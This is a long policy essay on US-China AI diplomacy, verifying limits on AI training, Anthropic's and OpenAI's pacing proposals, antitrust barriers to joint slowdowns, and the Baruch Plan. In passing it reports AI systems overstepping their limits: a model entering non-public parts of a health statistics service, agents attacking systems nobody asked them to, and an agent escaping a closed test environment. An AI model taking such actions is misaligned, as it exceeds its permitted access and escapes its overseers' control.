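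China's official summary, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no agreement on guardrails or military AI. It records Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Xi may well have agreed to more in private, but China has not publicly committed to what Bessent described.

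| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Discussion of risks; concern about Chinese misuse | Discussion of risks; objection to American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Protocol against non-state actors; possible guardrails | A dialogue between the governments |
| Washington, September 2026 | "SI" dialogue and incident channel | "AI" dialogue and incident channel |
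| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Joint safety measures; humans involved in major military action | Xi's call for coordination and human control |

On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump also told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump can oppose such rules and still have an understanding with Xi, because an informal promise between two presidents creates no international body, places no legal duty on American companies and does not need the Senate's approval. For the same reasons, either president can drop the promise at any time.

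Very little of this is visibly operating. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after a warning. China's summary of the meeting mentions neither the channel nor whether the exchange planned for November took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

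### Why rivals talk at all

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, but if the model had entered a Chinese government network, officials in Beijing might have had only a few hours to decide whether the intrusion was an accident or an American attack.

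A quick warning could prevent that mistake, but only if the other side believes it. A government that had deliberately launched an attack could also call it an accident. The warning would be more convincing if it included details the recipient could check, such as when the model started and which addresses it connected from. American officials might hesitate to share such details with a country they accuse of hacking. Christopher LaRoche argued in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, summarised by EconoTimes, that the two governments also lack shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning.

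Communication in a crisis also depends on both sides being willing to take the call. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis begins. The two governments made some progress on this outside AI at the Washington summit, where they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

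Misuse by third parties should be an easier subject. If a terrorist group used a model to make a biological weapon, or criminals used one to disrupt the financial system, both countries could suffer badly and neither would gain an advantage over the other. Concern about relative gains therefore gives them little reason to refuse to cooperate, which may be why Bessent chose this subject in May.

It is much harder for the two governments to agree to limit their own use of AI. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* reports that both are testing what advanced models can do in cyberattacks, possibly for use against each other. In November 2025 Anthropic accused Beijing of using its Claude model to automate parts of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. By May 2026 the US National Security Agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos model. Officials who want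 to keep such tools have good reason to define "misuse" in a way that excludes their own government's use of them.

### Whether Beijing is negotiating in earnest

McGuire writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the United States sent technical experts to the 2024 talks in Geneva, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, concludes that Beijing treats safety talks mainly as a way to get technology it needs to catch up. Melanie Hart, a former State Department official, told reporters that China had used the earlier talks primarily to gather information about the United States, and suggested watching whether it sends technical experts in future.

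Both describe real behaviour, but from one side's point of view. A government that wanted a safety agreement and thought export controls were unfair would also complain about them. Such talks are also partly meant for gathering information. If Chinese officials learn how American companies test models for dangerous abilities, Chinese companies may test their own models better.

McGuire recommends confining the talks to safety while tightening chip controls as far as possible. Before the Beijing summit, he estimated that China was eight months behind the United States and thought that tighter controls could widen the gap to eighteen or twenty-four months. In his view, if China felt that far behind, it would fear American AI enough to accept limits on its own AI in return for even modest limits on the United States.

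The history McGuire cites only partly supports this. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement and a limited nuclear test ban in 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The Soviet Union was well behind in nuclear weapons at the time, which fits the argument for pressure, but it then spent the rest of the decade building enough missiles to catch up. The plan also depends on American leaders accepting limits when their lead is largest. Gonzalez (2026) reports in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* that Bessent has said "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. An official who believes that would find it hard to give up part of a two-year lead.

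Others think narrow deals are possible without first changing the balance of power. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder even these. Camp and Bachman, who work at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, proposed building on the Lima statement with official talks about military AI and including more scientists in unofficial meetings. The Lima statement is their best evidence, because the two governments agreed to it while the United States was restricting chip sales. McGuire replies that nuclear launch is probably the only military use of AI that both governments would willingly give up.

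Chinese accounts blame the chip controls. Fudan University's analysis calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity". It says that the conditions attached to American chip sales, including a share of the revenue for the US government and testing on American soil, have heightened Chinese fears of tampering. An official in Beijing can indeed count the chips that arrive, but can't see how seriously Washington takes safety talks. However, Washington could ease the controls purely to help Nvidia, so chip deliveries are better evidence of its trade policy than of its commitment to AI safety.

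Each side also tells its public that the other needed the talks more. Bessent said the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators attributed the September summit to American fears that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Both accounts are probably meant for domestic opponents of concessions. They make the talks easier to defend, but a government that has told its public the other side needed them more will find it harder to concede anything.

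### How quickly cheating must come to light

McGuire's strongest objection is that an agreement limiting AI would be "impossible to verify". How much this matters depends on what a government could gain by cheating before anyone noticed.

Let R be a state's payoff in each period when both restrain themselves, T its payoff from racing alone and P its payoff when both race. The weight it gives to the next period compared with the present one is δ, a number between 0 and 1. If it keeps the agreement for good, its total payoff is R/(1 − δ). If it cheats, it gets T for the n periods before the other side notices. Cooperation then ends for good and it gets P in every later period, for a total of [T(1 − δⁿ) + Pδⁿ]/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when:

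δⁿ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

In the earlier example, a state that was quite sensitive to relative gains valued racing alone at 4.5, joint restraint at 4 and joint racing at 2. The right-hand side is then 0.5/2.5, or 0.2. If each period is a month and δ is 0.9, the other side can take up to 15 months to notice. If δ is 0.6, it has only 3 months. The deadline gets much tighter as racing alone becomes more tempting:

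| Payoff from racing alone (T) | Minimum value of δⁿ | Months available if δ = 0.9 | Months available if δ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.2 | 15 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 2 | Less than 1 |

The last row roughly describes people who expect the first country to build superintelligence to dominate the other. They would put T very high. Their δ might also be low, because they expect the race to end soon or, for a leader near the end of a term, for more ordinary reasons. Almost no inspection system would be fast enough for them. People can therefore disagree about verification because they disagree about how decisive AI will be.

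The agreement can hold even if detection is uncertain. If the other side has the same chance, q, of discovering the cheating each month, the agreement holds when q is at least (1 − δ)(T − R)/[δ(R − P)]. With T at 4.5, this minimum is about one in six if δ is 0.6 and one in thirty-six if δ is 0.9. Occasional surprise inspections might be enough, but they would need to produce few false alarms, since the formula assumes that a single discovery ends cooperation permanently.

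### What the two sides could observe

Large data centres are the easiest to find. An H200 chip uses about 700 watts, or perhaps twice that with its share of the server and cooling, so 75,000 chips would need roughly 100 megawatts. Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but the images can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

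There may be little time to detect cheating. Fudan University's analysis cites a Reuters report that Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its maximum on 16-bit numbers, a company with 75,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 39 days. Inspections every three months would meet the deadline for a δ of 0.6, but a run could start and finish between them. The formula assumes that the cheater loses its advantage once the other side finds out. Because a cheater could keep a finished model, the practical deadline for detecting a training run is the end of the run.

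Inspectors could check a training run while it was under way. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly record a compact fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a log of the training, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to see whether they got the same fingerprints. They would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If a company secretly used 1,000 of its 100,000 registered chips for a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 chips would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But inspectors can sample only chips they know about, so they would miss smuggled and unregistered ones.

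In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful than McGuire. They think states could eventually check rules on large-scale AI through six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. Because the approaches overlap, a cheater would have to defeat several at once. But nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of these technologies, so they could not support an agreement signed in Miami this month. "Impossible to verify" is therefore fairly accurate about limits on training today, but too strong as a permanent judgement.

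Software is the hardest part. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes when stored as 16-bit numbers, so it fits on a pocket-sized drive. Better training methods also reduce the number of chips needed for a violation. If they cut the necessary compute to a third each year, a training run that needs 75,000 chips today would need about 8,300 in two years to finish in the same time. Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers, can also save compute, and the White House has accused Chinese actors of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale.

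These problems push verification proposals towards very low thresholds. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which fit in two ordinary servers. Satellites could not detect so few servers, and searching for them would require far more access to offices and laboratories than either government has shown any sign of accepting.

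Rules about releasing models can be verified with much less intrusion. For example, both governments could agree that no company should publish a model's weights before testing whether it could help someone make biological weapons. Everyone would notice a release within hours, and the other side could repeat the tests on the published model to check that they were honest. Such a rule would address the third-party misuse that worries both governments, but it would not cover models that a company or an army kept to itself.

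Nobody outside a command centre could verify the promise that a human will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, because operators could change the software in minutes. The promise may hold anyway, because a government that let an AI launch its missiles would endanger itself as well as its rival. If cheating is worth less than restraint (T is below R), the agreement needs no inspectors. The wider military promise that Bessent described is less secure, because an air-defence system that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Each side would be tempted to remove the human, and neither could see the other do it.

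### What companies contributed

Nvidia, through Jensen Huang, was closer to the summits than any other supplier of AI technology. The White House left Huang off its first list of business leaders for the Beijing trip, but he boarded the president's plane when it stopped in Alaska. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that he was also at the Washington summit.

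Reuters reported the approval of the H200 sales during the Beijing visit, but it is unclear whether Huang influenced the decision. American rules had allowed officials to consider such sales since January. The US trade representative said that chip controls were not a major topic of the meeting, and Trump first said that the subject had not come up and then said that it had. The public accounts do not connect Nvidia to the AI dialogue or the incident channel.

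During the Beijing summit, Anthropic tried to influence the chip debate by publishing a report warning that Chinese developers could use overseas data centres and other loopholes to narrow the American lead to a few months. The Commerce Department's November rule on overseas data centres closely matches that warning, but Congress and the press were also demanding action by then. The rule may have made the Shenzhen talks harder, so Anthropic's lobbying for tighter controls and its support for safety rules could have worked against each other.

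Companies probably affected the talks most through the models they built. Shortly before the Beijing visit, Bessent spoke of "a step change in the power of one large language model". He also said the government was consulting Google and OpenAI about when they would release their next models. Models like these gave officials a reason to discuss the dangers with China. Officials depended on companies to explain what the models could do, and these briefings could have influenced which risks reached the agenda. No published record shows that a company proposed the dialogue or drafted its terms, but a delegation list or an official summary would be unlikely to reveal this if it had happened.

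Chinese companies have repeatedly called American export controls their greatest constraint, and Chinese diplomats made the same complaint in Geneva. The companies may have persuaded the government, or both may have noticed the same shortage independently.

The incident channel will depend on companies even if they had no part in creating it, because a government can't warn another about an accident it hasn't heard of. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, which may already be too long to wait before warning another government. California allows 15 days for most incidents, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under both laws, developers report to state officials rather than to the federal government. If an American model broke into a Chinese network, the speed of the US warning to China could depend on whether the developer chose to alert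 the federal government.

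## When leading AI companies ask for limits

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each published a plan to restrain the most advanced AI, including their own. A company that only wanted to obstruct regulation would have little reason to do this. AI company leaders may ask for limits because they fear what they are building, because the limits would hurt competitors more, or because a mild rule now could prevent a strict one later. The plans don't show which motive applies, so the companies' record on actual bills matters more.

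### OpenAI's changing position

At the Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman proposed an agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. Independent auditors would check whether companies met its safety standards. Later that month Altman and two colleagues wrote that superintelligence would probably need an international body like the IAEA, and that leading developers could agree to limit how fast their models improved each year. They wanted to exempt smaller companies and open-source projects from these rules.

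In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. George Stigler had made the same argument about industries that use regulation to keep out newcomers. LeCun also had an interest, because Meta was giving away the weights of its models and stood to lose from restrictions on doing so.

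OpenAI then opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and in 2025 Altman told senators that requiring approval before a release would be disastrous. By September 2026 the company was asking for rules again. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for linked national and international standards, with common measurements and incident reports, under American leadership. Altman made a similar appeal to the UN Security Council that month.

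In October Altman described three possible futures to OpenAI's staff, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), which summarises a report by The Information. Governments could create a body like the IAEA, the main AI companies could merge, or one company could get far enough ahead to stop all the others. Altman preferred the first and rejected the third, but said OpenAI could not let itself fall behind while it waited for everyone to agree.

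A company can ask for limits while racing without being hypocritical. In the earlier payoff table, a player could prefer joint restraint to a joint race and still do better by racing if the others raced. A company in that position should welcome a law that also binds its competitors, but OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have bound every large developer operating in California. OpenAI said such rules should be federal, a reason that became harder to accept once Altman had opposed federal approval too.

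### Anthropic's plan and its six-week delay

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

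In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asking for an American law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a power to hold back models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities. The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Amodei still called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

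Anthropic also made some commitments without waiting for a law. It delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It promised to try a 14-day waiting period and stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

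The delay would probably postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median estimate of only two to three days from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic's other research continues. If its researchers find better training methods in December, the January run can use them and recover much of the lost time. Customers might still have to wait weeks longer for a new product, so the delay could cost Anthropic a fair amount of money while giving society very little extra time.

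Waiting periods cause longer delays in the same model. If companies observed a 14-day wait the whole time AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, and delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges, and Lifland wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. But the ranking of the measures makes sense, because a waiting period delays the use of each new model in research, while delaying a training run leaves most research unaffected.

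Anthropic has begun admitting outside evaluators, though the public may learn only a limited amount from their work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose these removals, so readers know that they cannot check most of the reasons for its conclusions.

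### OpenAI's limits and how to measure them

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives this as a reason to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The plan did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

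OpenAI suggests measuring perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts text better. The model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p over a long text, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options.

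Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores, and a week later, on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with Anthropic's. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It covers only pretraining and misses reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. Companies could also game the measure, and a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

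A limit based on perplexity would be unusually easy to game because companies, which usually want good scores, would want their models to look worse than they are. A developer could stop pretraining just short of the threshold and use the rest of its computing power for the second stage. The resulting model would pass the test but might be more dangerous than one that failed it. Any treaty that used perplexity this way would have the same problem.

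| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Own commitments in these plans | Six-week delay; 14-day waiting period as an experiment; embedded evaluators; no general release of new frontier models until filters improve | Not to build superintelligence in a way that surrenders human control |
| Requests to other companies | Admit evaluators; agree on standards and a slower pace | Make the same promise; agree on capability limits |
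| Requests to governments | A law with five elements; support for coordination between companies; chip controls; talks with China | Linked national and international standards, led by the United States |

Anthropic's delay and waiting period have stated lengths, so they are easier to check than OpenAI's general promise. But OpenAI said it had already paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

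### Three explanations and the record

If a company's concern is sincere, we would expect it to make some sacrifices before its competitors do, support laws that bind it, and keep supporting them when the political mood changes. If it wants to burden newcomers and developers of open-weight models, it should favour licences and audits that apply to small companies as well as large ones. If it wants to prevent stricter law, it should offer voluntary pledges when legislation looks likely, support weak bills over strong ones, and ask for federal rules that override state rules.

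| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Sought weaker enforcement, then said benefits probably outweighed costs | Opposed it | Governor vetoed it |
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | Opposed it | Had asked the White House for relief from state laws | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Endorsed it | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or EU arrangements instead | Governor signed it |

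OpenAI's record fits the third explanation best. It supported licences when no bill would have created them, but resisted binding rules once legislators in Brussels and Sacramento had drafted some. Brockman's case is especially awkward because he signed the November plan after giving heavily to a super PAC network that wants light regulation. But OpenAI's leaders may have changed their minds in 2026, when their own agents began causing serious incidents, so the company's position on the bills of 2027 will be better evidence of its current views than its position on SB 1047.

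Anthropic's record fits sincere concern better, though not perfectly. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the measures the company backed. These measures mostly require transparency, and Anthropic was already publishing a safety framework, so it would have to change little to comply. The November essay is harder to explain as an attempt to avoid regulation. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei says that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company trying to escape stricter laws would normally ask for the opposite on both points.

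Federal lobbying filings are of limited help because they name the bills and subjects a company lobbied on but not which side it took. They do show that OpenAI spent little on federal lobbying in 2023, the year Altman asked for licensing.

The claim that these rules are meant to keep out start-ups has less support. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act reserve their main duties for companies with very large revenues. A newcomer that wants to train a leading model already needs billions of dollars for chips, so an audit would add relatively little to its costs. Open-weight developers have more reason to worry, because they cannot recall weights they have published. If regulators ordered a dangerous model withdrawn, Anthropic could switch off its service, but an open-weight developer could not comply. A strict withdrawal rule would therefore favour closed models, even if nobody intended it to.

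Competition among the leading companies may matter more than competition from start-ups. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another. If both must stop at the same capability limit, the second will catch up within three months. If both must wait 90 days before using each new model in research, the first can keep its lead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argued that Anthropic should not set the pace because it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic did propose a waiting period, and OpenAI proposed a common limit, consistent with their self-interest. However, Amodei also wants to hold back models that pass certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic could lose its lead as a result.

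Restraint can also help a company hire. Amodei writes that recruits often choose Anthropic for its responsible practices and that competitors then copy those practices. Constantin notes that 1,134 staff at OpenAI and other AI companies had joined the calls for restraint in July. Managers who ignored them might lose people who are very hard to replace.

The federal government has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord may have reduced the pressure for a law, but the White House already opposed strict regulation, so companies had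 little need to persuade it to choose a voluntary approach.

### Why competitors can't simply agree to slow down

Even companies that sincerely want to slow down together may break the law by doing so. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as those to fix prices or limit output, and judge others by weighing their benefits against their harms. Nobody knows which approach courts would take to an agreement to delay AI models. A company that violates the act can face a criminal fine of up to $100 million, its executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

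Good intentions are a poor defence in antitrust cases. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against it and said such arguments should be made to Congress. Courts have reason to be suspicious, because companies can also agree to hold back improvements that the public needs. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

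American companies may, however, lobby together for a law that would slow them all down. The Supreme Court protected joint lobbying in 1961, in a case about the railways' campaign against the trucking industry, the same rivalry Stigler studied. If Congress then imposed a waiting period, companies could obey it without making any agreement with each other. A company that wanted joint restraint would therefore have a good legal reason to ask for regulation, and so would one that wanted to hurt its competitors.

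Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as something each company could adopt individually, which is legally safer than a signed agreement. Some legal risk remains, because the Federal Trade Commission has treated a public invitation to competitors to raise prices as unlawful. The agency has not said whether it would treat an invitation to delay a dangerous model the same way.

The companies want the US government to reduce this legal risk. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support", and Gold reports that AI companies were discussing antitrust that autumn. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". On the right, The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) accused the companies of wanting to form a cartel.

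The critics are right that much cooperation needs no antitrust exemption. Companies can publish their test methods and warn one another about accidents without agreeing on when to train a model. According to Huxiu, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are already planning a joint standards body, although they disagree about whether it should test models itself. An exemption would matter for agreements on the timing or capability of models. Congress could limit it to those subjects, require the Justice Department to approve each agreement, ban discussion of prices and set an expiry date. The Defense Production Act already lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and give them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies.

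### The developers outside the agreement

An American exemption would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If only the American companies slow down, they lose their lead once the total delay equals it. With an eight-month lead, they could stop for eight months or work at half speed for sixteen. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. If his figures are right, American companies usually could not delay that long on their own and stay ahead.

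This may be slightly too pessimistic, because a slower American frontier would probably also slow the Chinese developers that learn from American models through distillation. But Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than any plausible lead. Lifland would pause American research as soon as possible to show Beijing that the United States is serious, then negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed, Lifland would resume research as slowly as the competition allowed.

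Amodei would lengthen the lead instead. Alongside talks with China, he wants Congress to pass the AI OVERWATCH, MATCH and Chip Security Acts, all three now in the defence bill. If tighter controls widened the lead to eighteen or twenty-four months, as McGuire hopes, American companies could slow down for a year and still be ahead. Much of the burden of American caution would then fall on China, which is unlikely to make Beijing more willing to accept limits of its own. The same controls would also protect Anthropic from Chinese competitors, so no one can tell from its support whether safety or sales matters more to it.

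A waiting period that applied in both countries would avoid some of these difficulties, but it would be hard to verify, because an inspector would have to know what a company's researchers were doing with a model that nobody outside the company had seen. Embedded evaluators could find this out at Anthropic, although the company already worries about what METR might reveal to its competitors. A Chinese company would have to give the same access to foreigners, or to Chinese evaluators whom Washington trusted.

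## Nuclear energy: from the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The first negotiators on nuclear weapons also disagreed about whether to let foreigners into a country's most secret workplaces. In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs. Under the Baruch Plan, it offered to hand control of the technology to an international authority, on terms that the Soviet Union refused. In 1968 the two governments sponsored the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which still limits the spread of nuclear weapons. They were still rivals, but the treaty did not require either of them to give up any bombs.

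### A plan to own the dangerous parts

In January 1946 the US State Department set up a committee on atomic energy under Dean Acheson. The committee appointed five consultants: the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, David Lilienthal, who headed a public power company, and executives from Monsanto, General Electric and New Jersey Bell Telephone. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, the consultants unanimously rejected the obvious solution of banning the bomb and sending inspectors to check compliance.

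The consultants objected to each country running its own nuclear plants mainly because of rivalry between nations. Much of the work needed for nuclear power is also needed for bombs, so countries would suspect their rivals of secretly switching to weapons, and that suspicion would tempt them to cheat too. Inspection would also be difficult. The consultants cited an estimate that guarding a single uranium separation plant would take 300 inspectors, who would have to check the staff as well as the instruments. They expected Americans to resent "prying" into industrial secrets as much as anyone else would. They also doubted that good scientists would want such a dreary job, and without good scientists, the inspectors would not recognise a new kind of factory.

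The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines, and the plants that turned their output into fissile material usable in bombs. Countries and companies could run safer reactors under licence. According to the chapter reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the Authority's ownership of mines would make violations much easier to spot, because any uranium mine outside its control would be illegal. An inspector would only have to find the mine, not prove what its owner intended. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would gain a large advantage if the scheme collapsed and governments seized the plants on their own soil.

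The plan relied on "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a bomb, but Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that no such fuel is possible. The licensed reactors would therefore have needed much closer supervision than the consultants expected.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present an American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the international authority but demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which the five permanent members of the Security Council could not veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working.

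Critics, including Acheson, thought the argument over the veto was pointless because, if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided. Baruch also wanted an early survey of uranium supplies, including the Soviet Union's, and left more of the mining and refining to private companies. Zaidi and Dafoe think he may have wanted to protect business, to limit the risk to the United States, and to avoid looking like a "messenger boy" for the consultants. The change on mining suited companies, but it's unclear whether any company asked for it. Soviet objections were mainly to other parts of the plan.

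Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, while committees worked out how to exchange information and check compliance. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. In July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko said the United States greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. The Soviet position softened that autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies.

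The commission adopted a report based on Baruch's principles on 30 December 1946, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In a newspaper account of the vote, Kihss (1946) called the veto over punishments the only major disagreement. But that same day Gromyko repeated his demand for an early ban on the bomb, so the two sides still disagreed about who should act first. The Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, and the plan never took effect. Soviet scientists tested their first bomb in August 1949.

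### Why neither side would go first

Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, explained the Soviet objection at the time. He thought the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

This was a dispute about relative gains. Suppose full international control is worth 4 to each country and an arms race is worth 2 to each. If the process stops halfway, the country that has already made its concession gets 1 and the other gets 4. In Grieco's formula, where k is the weight a country gives to the gap between them, the first country values that outcome at 1 − 3k. It should go first only if it thinks the chance that the other will finish the process is at least:

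(1 + 3k)/(3 + 3k)

The minimum is one-third if k is 0 and two-thirds if k is 1. Both governments could therefore prefer full control to an arms race and still refuse to make the first concession.

Dividing the process into smaller steps can help, because each step exposes a country to less risk. That is harder when the concession is information, which cannot be taken back. The United States could have rebuilt its bombs if the agreement had failed, but the Soviet Union could not have made the locations of its laboratories secret again, and some American generals favoured attacking before it had a bomb. The American offer was also partly irreversible, because Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped country up to a year of a five-year bomb programme.

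### Did either side want a deal?

Zaidi and Dafoe think the consultants sincerely believed in their plan, but that by mid-1946 the US administration had given up hope and was negotiating for propaganda. They cite one historian who thinks Baruch designed the plan as a propaganda ploy. Others put more weight on his vanity and caution.

There is less doubt about Stalin, who had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The cables show that he followed the negotiations closely, but he would also have done so if he only wanted to embarrass Washington. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up building a bomb. Gromyko's testimony is useful because he was there, but he also had the benefit of hindsight.

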